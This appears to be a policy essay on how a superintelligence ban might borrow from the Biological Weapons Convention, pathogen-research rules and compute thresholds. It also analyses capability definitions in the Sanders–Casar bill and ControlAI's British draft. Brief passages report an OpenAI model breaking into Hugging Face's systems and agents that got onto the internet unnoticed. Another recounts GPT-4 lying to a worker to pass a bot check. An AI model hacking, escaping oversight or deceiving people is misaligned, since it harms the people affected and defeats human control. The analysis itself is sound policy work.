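The UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 member states, none of which has to admit inspectors. A British draft of 1969 would have let the UN secretary-general investigate complaints that a country had used biological weapons, but the final text dropped even that provision. The Soviet Union had long refused to let foreign inspectors onto its territory, and the United States did not insist. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, after his advisers concluded that such weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear ones, which implied that the United States would lose little if another country cheated.

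A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the three governments that keep the convention's official documents, the United States, Britain and Russia, each have a veto. Members are supposed to report on their laboratories each year, but many do not. Fluegel calls the result a "gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

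From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol for verifying compliance. The final draft, about 200 pages long, would have required governments to declare the laboratories and factories most useful to a weapons programme. An international body would have visited a random selection of these sites and could have investigated suspected violations at short notice. In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected the draft and said that no amendment would make it acceptable. Its negotiators argued that the visits would miss real violators while exposing American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. The other governments did not go ahead without the United States.

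The American objection was partly right, because a government could have kept its weapons work out of the declared buildings. But nuclear inspections can't rule this out either. Iraq is some evidence that inspectors can do better than the sceptics expect. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of nutrient for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. The inspectors had unusual powers, but the clue they followed was the size of these imports, which had no peaceful justification. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons.

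In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. Fluegel urged diplomats to use the political opening, although he reported that nobody expected AI alone to fill the gap. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* describes a lunchtime event in Geneva that December, where an American under-secretary of state listed ways AI could help governments fill in their reports, flag worrying research and monitor supply chains. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI.

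The vagueness is justified because software depends on what a government publishes or lets others collect, and has no special means of distinguishing a vaccine project from a weapons project that uses the same equipment. Within those limits, it can sift publications, purchases and satellite pictures much faster than people can, and might have flagged Iraq's imports sooner.

A working group that members set up in 2022 has been trying to agree on ways to strengthen the treaty. It failed to finish in December 2025, and Russia then blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting. On verification, the group's draft report mainly proposed creating another working group. By the end of the August 2026 session, the group had made progress on how to review new science but was still split over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. It had five negotiating days left before it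 was due to report to a review conference in 2027 (NTI, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, 2026). On 7 December Guterres reminded the group that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention on the day it opened, 10 April 1972, and became one of its three depositaries. Within about two years, Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines. Much of its work was to develop biological weapons, alongside older military laboratories and a branch that worked on diseases of crops and livestock. The whole programme was the largest of its kind in history, and at its height it employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. Nearly all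 of it was illegal under the convention, which the Soviet Union had helped to write.

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a closed industrial city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security service removed hospital records. The United States voiced its suspicions the following year. Soviet doctors defended the meat story in detail to foreign colleagues, and some respected American scientists found it plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade Nixon's government to give up germ weapons.

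Meselson took a team to the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. They interviewed the victims' families and mapped where each victim had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind from a military laboratory, and livestock had died in villages further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on one particular day. The team published this evidence in *Science* in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak.

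Western governments learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989. Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev's government in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites. The experts saw equipment on a scale that medical work could not easily explain, but their hosts offered peaceful explanations and admitted nothing. The two governments said little in public, partly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev.

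President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the visits ended within a few years. Later Russian governments have been much less forthcoming.

An insider revealed the programme's scale only seventeen years after the signing, and the government took another three years to admit it. American intelligence had satellites and a strong motive to look, but even an accident that killed dozens of people did not settle the matter. A country that hid an AI project for even two years could finish several generations of models.

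The lack of inspections hurt the honest party too. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat manager who left for the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation and assumed that the Americans had merely hidden their work better. The United States had stopped, but it could not prove it. Supporters of an AI ban usually want verification to catch cheats, but they need it just as much to reassure a government that is tempted to cheat because it thinks everyone else does.

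### Weapons that few armies wanted

The Soviet case is the convention's worst failure, but it is not typical. In recent compliance reports, the State Department accuses Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes, which both deny, and raises doubts about a few other countries. The great majority of members are under no serious suspicion. No government now publicly defends biological weapons or claims a right to them, though several defend their nuclear arsenals. UNODA credits the convention with a strong norm against biological weapons, which seems fair.

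It is unclear how much the convention has done to stop states from developing these weapons. Lewis thinks biological weapons are unpredictable, difficult to deploy and as likely to infect the attacker as the enemy. Nixon's advisers held a similar view, so the United States could give the weapons up before there was a treaty. If most generals agree, most members would have no programme even without the convention, much as many states never wanted nuclear weapons.

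This explanation fits America better than the Soviet Union, whose planners thought the weapons were useful and spent heavily on them. Without verification, the ban restrained countries that did not want the weapons but not the Soviet Union, which wanted them most. Advanced AI is closer to the Soviet case, since companies and governments are spending heavily to get it.

Nixon could accept a ban without inspections because he reasoned that American nuclear weapons would deter an attack even if the Soviets cheated. If superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of an AI ban believe, retaliation would come too late, so their ban would need much better verification than the convention has ever had. Supporters can still cite the convention as evidence that nearly every government may come to regard a technology as illegitimate, and that a short definition can last half a century.

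### From a treaty to a criminal law

The convention binds governments, and each has to pass its own laws against private weapon makers. In the United States, a 1989 statute allows a life sentence for anyone who knowingly develops or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon. The statute applies the general-purpose criterion in criminal law, so prosecutors have to show that the agent was meant as a weapon. They could not show this in the case of Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man who ordered plague bacteria by post in 1995. Merely having the bacteria was not a crime, so they charged him with fraud for misrepresenting his laboratory to the supplier.

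Congress tightened the law twice after letters containing anthrax killed five people in the autumn of 2001. The first change made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to possess an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, so prosecutors no longer had to prove a plan to attack anyone. In 2002 Congress also required a register for the most dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents. The register covered 226 institutions and 8,599 people in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Each institution must have plans for safety, security and accidents, and officials must review the list of agents at least every two years.

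So the United States also added a list. A list suits police and suppliers because they can check a name on it without judging anyone's motives, but it cannot rule out misuse by people with permission. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an army laboratory researcher who was authorized to handle the bacteria. He died before any trial, and a panel of the National Academies later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the question.

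The register also covers only listed agents, so a scientist can make an unlisted germ more dangerous without breaking its rules. Outside the register, no general federal law enforces laboratory safety with penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The government has relied mostly on its power to withhold research money. That power covers universities very well, but one estimate puts a quarter of American research on human pathogens in the private sector.

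### Judging an experiment before its result

Some biologists alter germs to learn which changes would make them more dangerous, hoping to prepare vaccines and spot natural outbreaks early. Critics think an accident could start the pandemic that the research is meant to prevent. Two such studies of bird flu caused an uproar in 2011, and American policy began to change after several unrelated accidents in government laboratories.

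| Date | Measure | Effect on federally funded research |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Halted selected work on influenza, SARS and MERS; officials sent 18 letters to 14 institutions |
| 2017 | Review framework | Ended the pause and let projects resume after a review by the funding department |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | Widened the range of germs and experiments under review, from May 2025 |
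| May 2025 | Executive order | Suspended "dangerous gain-of-function" work and ordered a new policy |
| July 2026 | New policy | Barred funding for seven kinds of outcome and created one national review body |

Each of these measures requires someone to predict what an experiment will produce. The US Government policy of July 2026 spreads the prediction over several steps:

1. Before applying for money, the lead scientist declares in writing whether the work might produce a barred outcome, such as a germ that spreads more easily or resists treatment.
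2. If it might, a committee of at least five people at the institution weighs the risks and benefits.
3. The national body reviews the proposal, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the funding agency.
4. The scientist changes the experiment so that the barred outcome should not occur.
5. If the work starts to look dangerous anyway, the scientist stops at once and tells the funder within 24 hours.

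The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless. A false declaration could count as fraud against the government, because the policy makes compliance a condition of payment. These precautions are sensible because the person who first judges whether a project is harmless is also seeking funding for it.

Under the policy, research "has the potential" for a bad outcome if experts in the field would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. A separate condition covers whether the consequences could be serious, but the definition does not multiply likelihood by severity.

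Suppose one experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a strain that would kill 10 million people if it escaped, and another has a 1 in 2 chance of producing one that would kill 1,000. If each strain would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping, the expected deaths are 10 for the first experiment, twenty times the 0.5 for the second. Yet reviewers might excuse the first as highly unlikely to produce its strain and spend their 90 days on the second. An AI regulator who copied the definition would have the same problem, because a sceptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% could call it highly unlikely in good faith, and the project would go ahead without review.

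Reviewers may disagree about whether a rule covers a study even after the result is known. American money supported a study of bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, published in 2016. Some critics say that the 2014 pause should have stopped it. Others reply that it did not qualify, because the original virus could already infect human cells and the altered versions were no more transmissible. The funding agency reportedly agreed with them. The Congressional Research Service warns that a broad definition covers harmless work, a narrow one has little effect, and scientists can work around either.

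Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, said the July policy might turn out too lax or too strict in practice, according to a 科技导报 article republished by 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Forty projects that officials had halted in 2025 stayed halted under the new policy. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The executive order had given officials 120 days to write the policy, but they took more than fourteen months. A pause on AI until a new agency has written its rules would probably also take longer than planned.

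An AI developer could follow much the same five steps. Training takes weeks or months, so a company can stop partway, test the model and report anything unexpected. That is easier than recovering a germ that has escaped from a laboratory. But the duty to stop works only if somebody notices the problem, and OpenAI was slow to notice the agents that had got onto the internet. A biologist also knows a good deal about a germ before altering it, while an AI developer has to judge a new model from earlier, weaker ones that it is designed to surpass.

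Under the policy, scientists who use federal money may still design dangerous germs in software, unless the work involves a country or institution that the government distrusts. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that officials will monitor AI in biology through a group of agencies instead of banning it. The restrictions begin when someone plans to make the germ, which is reasonable because a design harms nobody until a laboratory builds it. An AI ban has no such later step to restrict, because the finished computation is itself dangerous.

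### Purpose and general-purpose AI

Governments could sign a treaty closely modelled on Article I, promising never to develop AI that has no justification for peaceful purposes. Most probably would, but the treaty would do little about superintelligence, because a company that builds it to cure cancer has a peaceful purpose. Supporters of a ban fear that the system would escape control whatever its makers wanted, so a rule about motives would permit the project they most want to stop. The limits on pathogen research are a closer model because they depend on what an experiment might produce, regardless of the scientists' motives.

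Regulators can also learn less from the purpose of an AI model than from the purpose of a stock of germs. Developers train one set of weights to do almost anything that people do with language and code, and the skills that let it repair a program also help it break into one. Size is no better a guide, because a model ten times as large may just be a better assistant, whereas a tonne of anthrax has no medical use.

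A purpose rule could still play a limited role in a ban by exempting narrow systems, such as one that reads medical scans. The exemption would have to depend on what the system can do as well as what its owner sells it for. Otherwise a company could train a general model, offer it only to hospitals, and keep the model's other capabilities.

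## Limits set by computing power

A ban on superintelligence has to apply before anyone builds the system, when there is nothing yet to test. Several lawmakers have therefore focused on the amount of computation used in training. A compute threshold is a legal cutoff set at some number of floating-point operations (FLOP).

A developer must choose the size of the model and the amount of training text before it reserves the chips. These two figures give the approximate computing power the run will use, so the developer knows in advance whether it will exceed a limit. Prosecutors could prove that knowledge from the company's own plans, which is much easier than proving that a drug seller knew a chemical resembled a listed one.

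Performing a large number of FLOP also requires expensive equipment. An H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 25,000 of them would take about four months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and sixteen would take about 500 years.

The amount of computation a developer uses is a rough guide to how capable its model will be. If two developers use the same methods, the one that uses more computation usually gets the better model. But developers keep changing their methods, which makes computation a less reliable guide.

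### What the existing lines trigger

The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above that size to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same number that autumn in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence about risk. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the state checks what they say. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

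| Line (FLOP) | Source | Status | What happens above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | European Union's AI Act | Law; duties began in August 2025 | The law presumes "systemic risk": the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | The developer must publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
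| 10²⁶ | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Introduced in September 2025; not law | The developer must join a federal testing programme before release |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues | No government has adopted it | The coalition must approve and monitor the training run |
| 10²⁴ | Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues | No government has adopted it | Nobody may carry out the training run |

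Only the treaty draft forbids training. The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closest, since a developer that refuses the tests may not release its model and faces fines of at least $1 million a day. But the text that Legisletter reproduces defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the developer could still train the model and use it internally. The European threshold creates only a presumption. A developer may argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission may impose the same duties on a smaller model that worries it.

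The treaty's ban starts at a hundredth of the Californian figure. A low threshold is easier to justify for a ban than for a reporting rule, because a ban that misses one dangerous model may have failed altogether, whereas a reporting rule that misses one leaves the government with less information. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, so they chose a cautious number. The treaty would prohibit training any new model with as much computation as some that anyone can already download, such as DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴.

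### If plutonium behaved like computation

Chips and uranium are both scarce, as supporters who compare them say, but the comparison is much weaker for the thresholds. Specialists disagree about whether the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg of plutonium is too high by a factor of two or of eight, but physics keeps the amount needed for a bomb nearly fixed. The computation needed for a given level of AI ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year.

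Developers find better model designs, cleaner training text and better ways of adjusting the weights, so they can get the same ability from less computation. Researchers call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of many tests on one scale of ability and estimates a faster rate, about a factor of six each year.

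If *C* is the computation that some ability takes today and *g* is the yearly gain in efficiency, then after *t* years the same ability takes

**C ÷ gᵗ**

The time for the requirement to fall tenfold is log 10 ÷ log *g*, which is about 2.1 years at a threefold gain and 1.3 years at a sixfold gain. An ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would develop as follows:

| Years from now | Threefold gain per year | Sixfold gain per year |
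|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

If the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb fell at these rates, 8 kg today would become about 33 grams in five years at the slower rate and about one gram at the faster, amounts too small for inspectors to track.

The treaty draft would let people keep up to sixteen H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a reasonable safety margin on the day of signing. But an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take 10²² in 4.2 years if efficiency improved threefold each year, or in 2.6 years if it improved sixfold. The sixteen chips could then finish the work in 18 days.

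These figures may exaggerate the decay at the low end. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help very little in small training runs and much more in large ones. A discovery that makes a 10²⁵ run four times as efficient might do almost nothing for a run of 10²⁰. If so, small groups will not get all the gains that large laboratories report, and a threshold near 10²² would last longer than the table implies. Anyone evading the ban would also have to know the improved methods, many of which companies keep secret.

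Other evidence from 2026 suggests that progress has sped up. OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models showing how well each predicts unseen text from the company's own code after pretraining, the long first stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This sevenfold figure does not belong in the formula above, because error also falls when a company trains with more computation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a critic, thinks that this explains much of the faster fall. In gw's account, OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of stored-up research in larger runs. That is quite plausible, so a regulator cannot use the published figures to work out how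 fast a compute threshold is going out of date.

### The models that California's line missed

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that set new performance records, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP (Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). The figure covers the later stages of training as well as pretraining. Many of the world's most capable models therefore fall below California's threshold for identifying them.

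*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blames the law's compute threshold, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he later signed, uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047.

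Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. McCandlish says this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. The recommendation is sensible, but a tenfold reduction offsets only about fifteen months of progress if training efficiency improves sixfold a year.

The disclosure does less damage to the treaty draft, since a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would still be fifty times over its ban. But it changes the size of the project that a government would have to hide. The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread that began the day after Anthropic's announcement, calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying computation, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. One reply disputes this, arguing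 that Anthropic said "most" of its models, so the largest and most capable ones may have used more, and that the really dangerous abilities may require more still. Both could be right for a while. The reply gives reason to think that a treaty signed soon would work, but not that the same numbers would still work in five years.

### Ability that a training limit does not count

Falling requirements are a problem even if every developer trains a model once and then leaves it alone, which developers no longer do.

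Many current models can work through a problem at length before they answer, trying different approaches and checking their results. This takes extra computation each time somebody uses the model, and none of it counts towards a training limit. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up at around the time developers began using this approach on a large scale. Progress did not speed up on one of the tests it examined, which allows a model only five attempts at writing a program and no outside tools. This fits the idea that extra computation during use produced some of the gains on other tests, but developers adopted several new methods within the same few months, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

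Developers can also train an existing model further on tasks with checkable answers, a method called reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this later stage does not affect the error measured after pretraining. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same error after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than its o3 model but scored lower on the index, 137 against 149. The scores come from somewhat different test conditions, so the exact gaps mean little, but their direction is clear enough. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which can cause its own safety problems.

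A law can deal with part of this by adding up the computation used at every stage, and SB 53 counts later training towards its total. The sum is harder to apply when somebody downloads a published model and improves it, because they may have used a thousandth of the computation that the original developer did. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they are responsible for a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original computation. This spares thousands of small firms unnecessary paperwork, but the rule would suit a ban poorly because a modification far below a third may make a model dangerous.

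A third way to save computation is distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes how the company collected about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its large reasoning model, and used them to train much smaller models. One of these did better than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly with reinforcement learning. The small model benefits from the computation used to train the larger one, so a regulator who counts only the small model's own training will underestimate what it can do.

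Distillation is a smaller problem for a ban on superintelligence than for an ordinary safety rule. A student model seldom becomes much more capable than its teacher, so if the ban prevents anyone from training the teacher, there is nothing to copy. Further training and extra computation when a model is running are more worrying, because both can push a model beyond anything that existed when the ban began. The treaty is meant to have governments stop early for this reason. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, inspectors would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be much more intrusive.

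### Lowering the line and restricting research

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds will become less effective over time, and the treaty lets its members change them. If training became three times as efficient each year, the ban would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP within 2.1 years to keep AI ability at the same level. The permitted number of unmonitored chips would have to fall from sixteen to about five after one year, and to less than one after three. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, the number would be less than one after two years. Coalition inspectors would then have to police individual chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this could be done, and say it would be morally undesirable if it could.

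The proposed treaty would therefore restrict research that makes training more efficient. The proposal calls such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argues that ability depends on both computation and methods, so limiting only one lets ability grow through the other. Steady progress is easier to handle because officials can see it coming and adjust, but a sudden advance might give them no time. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about 7.2, according to an estimate cited in the proposal. After another advance of that size, an ability that had required 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above the ban, would require slightly less than 10²⁴. Researchers might also find a different approach to AI that needs far less computation, which would make the compute threshold useless.

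The argument is sound but limited. If the danger is as great as claimed, a compute threshold without limits on research is a temporary measure, and anyone who proposes one should say how long they expect it to last.

The proposal estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research. Governments would check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower protections. Inspectors of medium-sized training runs would permit only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

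These restrictions would lose much of the appeal of a compute threshold, which is that anyone can compare a number of FLOP with a limit. Officials would have to judge whether a paper on faster training "advances towards superintelligence" before anyone knew what the idea could do, much as reviewers of pathogen research do now. The same paper might make a medical model affordable for a poor hospital. Alignment research would suffer too, because researchers often have to train models to study them, and a method that makes a model easier to control may also make it more capable. Those proposing the restrictions hope that the damage outside AI would be negligible, but admit that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within it.

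Some of the models that the treaty would leave in use are also already helping to improve training methods. Interviews with ten thousand scientists would not reveal which experiments a scientist had asked a model to run overnight, but if those experiments used a large cluster, the chips would still be in monitored buildings.

Rules could limit the computation available for research without restricting ideas. Tadepalli (2026) argues for rules of this kind in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, using a model in which the speed of progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, times research computation raised to the power 0.45. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log everything its chips do and cap the share used to make models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%.

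On Tadepalli's model, a cut of that size would slow progress by about 42% if everything else stayed the same. The time for a threshold to lose a factor of ten would grow from 2.1 years to 3.6. That is a useful gain for a policy that lets scientists publish what they like, and it would apply to research by AI models as well as by people. But the gain depends on honest records, and Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough against a company that tries to cheat. They think extra checks could bring the error down to about 6%. Even with perfect records, a cap like this would only slow the threshold's decay, so a permanent ban would still require either lowering the threshold every few years or limiting the research itself.

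## Limits set by what an AI system can do

A capability threshold is a legal limit on what an AI system can do, regardless of how its developer trained it. More efficient training does not weaken the limit. A model that can break into a power station's computers is over the limit whether its training took 10²⁶ FLOP or 10²². But lawmakers have to define the forbidden ability, and regulators have to find out whether a particular model has it, which is much harder than counting the FLOP used in training.

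The American and British bills define superintelligence by ability. The American bill also has a compute threshold, but only for its temporary pause, which would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026).

### What counts as superintelligence

Sanders and Casar appear to have narrowed their definition between their early September summary and the bill they introduced about three weeks later. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had already put a different definition in their testing bill, which CongressDocket summarises. ControlAI's draft for Britain takes another approach.

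| Text | A superintelligent system is one that |
|---|---|
| Summary of the Sanders–Casar bill | shows, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of tasks; or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| Sanders–Casar bill as introduced | outperforms humans in most domains or tasks; or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
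| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | can work on its own for long periods and has superhuman mental abilities |
| ControlAI's draft | could seriously damage British security through its ability to overpower, evade or undermine the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police |

What the ban covers depends a great deal on whether a system has to match people or exceed them. Axios reported that OpenAI's president thought Astra, which the company released on the day Sanders and Casar announced the ban, might qualify as AGI. Astra may therefore count as a superintelligence under the wording of the summary. If a system has to outperform people in most domains, Astra probably falls short.

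Both American versions leave open which people a model is compared with, and on which tasks. A model might pass "most tasks" soon if the tasks are written exams, but much later if they include running a hospital or settling a strike. A model that outperforms the average adult may also do worse than every specialist. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses the higher standard in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He expects models at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. A court that compared models with the average adult would find the threshold crossed earlier.

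Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who hold the weights can often undo this training cheaply. Without the summary's words about easy modification, a company could claim that a model trained to refuse such requests lacked the ability to carry them out. "Easily" still needs to be defined by a figure, such as a sum of money or a number of days.

ControlAI's definition does not compare the system with human intelligence. A program that could only shut down the army's and the police's networks might therefore count as superintelligent in Britain, while a model that outdid every living scientist but had no such power might not. The result also depends on the authorities' defences, so a model could cross the threshold because a police force's software is weak, and drop back below it once the software is upgraded. The draft also does not make clear whether evading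 one of the four bodies is enough. Ordinary criminals evade the police every day, so much depends on the condition that the damage to national security be serious.

None of the four definitions makes an exception for a system that its owners can reliably control. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, thinks a pause of several years may be necessary until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment. But he opposes a permanent ban by one country (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Supporters of a ban can answer that exempting controllable systems would require someone to certify that a system is controllable, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

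### From the disaster to its precursors

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Katalina Hernandez objects to bans that define the forbidden system by the catastrophe it might cause. Some campaigners, for example, would forbid any AI that could lead to human extinction. The only conclusive proof that a system could do this is the extinction itself, and nobody would then be left to enforce the law. She argues that vague terms do limited damage in ordinary law because society survives if a court confuses murder with manslaughter. She wants the law to penalise dangerous conditions before any harm occurs, as American export law does when it punishes people for supplying restricted software without a licence. For AI, these conditions would include the ability to copy itself without help, to gather resources on a large scale and to deceive people systematically.

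Her objection only partly applies to the bills, because they refer to what a system *could* do, so the offence can be committed before any disaster happens. But prosecutors would still have to prove that a system could overthrow a government, and nobody can test that by experiment. Both bills therefore also restrict precursors, which are easier to test for.

According to Schlangen's article in Reason, the American bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and a system that displays any one of them is illegal. He and Roll Call between them name five:

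- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research;
- the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers;
- the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- the capacity to deceive humans;
- the capacity to modify its own functions.

The sixth is probably the ability to defeat a shutdown command. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reports that Sanders' office gave this as an example of what the bill would outlaw.

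Some of these traits are rare and alarming, but others are common. Read literally, the list covers a poker program that bluffs. It also covers GPT-4, a 2023 model that, in a test before its release, told a hired worker it had a visual impairment so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to block bots. A regulator could count only deception that serves a dangerous purpose, but would then have to decide which purposes are dangerous.

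ControlAI divides its precursors into resources, skills and "accelerants". The only resource the draft names is computing capacity on specialised AI chips, and it gives no figure. Ministers would also have to list four skills: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as weapons. The only accelerant named is the automation of AI research. Ministers could add to each category.

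The British draft mostly restricts improvement in the four skills, whereas the American bill forbids anyone to possess a system with a listed trait. A British developer could commit an offence by trying to produce a "material improvement", which is an increase in a skill that an expert in AI testing would consider meaningful. Existing models could stay in use, however good they are at hacking. A small company with a weak model might break the law by catching up with existing models, because the draft sets no baseline for measuring improvement.

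This could stop much more than the four skills suggest. A model that gets better at repairing programs usually gets better at breaking into them too. ControlAI foresaw this problem, and its draft requires ministers to write rules on abilities that improve a listed skill as a side effect. If strictly enforced, those rules would keep general-purpose models near their present level. ControlAI may want that, but the ban would then block considerably more useful AI than a ban on superintelligence alone.

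### Designs that stop just short of the line

When a limit is precise, companies know how close to it they may come, as Hernandez recognises. She compares AI developers to multinational companies that keep their tax affairs just inside the law and achieve perhaps 80% of what the law was supposed to prevent. She proposes a more precise limit with heavier penalties. But tax law is already extremely precise, and companies exploit its precision. In 2013 Britain added a deliberately vague rule that lets officials cancel the benefit of abusive tax schemes, even if the schemes comply with the letter of the law.

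The American ban on assault weapons, in force from 1994 to 2004, had the same problem. It banned certain guns by name, as well as semi-automatic rifles that took detachable magazines and had at least two features from a list that included a bayonet mount and a flash suppressor. Manufacturers removed a feature or two and kept selling much the same rifle.

AI companies would find it harder to avoid a limit by removing a feature. A rifle is about as deadly without a bayonet mount, but a model that cannot write good software loses much of its commercial value. The American bill also applies to a model that has only one of the listed traits. Lawmakers sometimes want companies to avoid a limit. For example, a company that stays within the law by leaving the details of biological weapons out of its training data makes its model less dangerous. A good precursor is therefore one whose removal reduces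 the danger.

The British rule on accelerants could fail this test. It covers AI research by systems that act with "material autonomy", and a system lacks this autonomy if a person specifies or approves its aims and methods before each important stage. A system could therefore escape the rule if an employee approved its research plans without reading them. Under ControlAI's definition of the four skills, "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement does not count, but its definition for automated research omits those words, which Parliament could add with one amendment.

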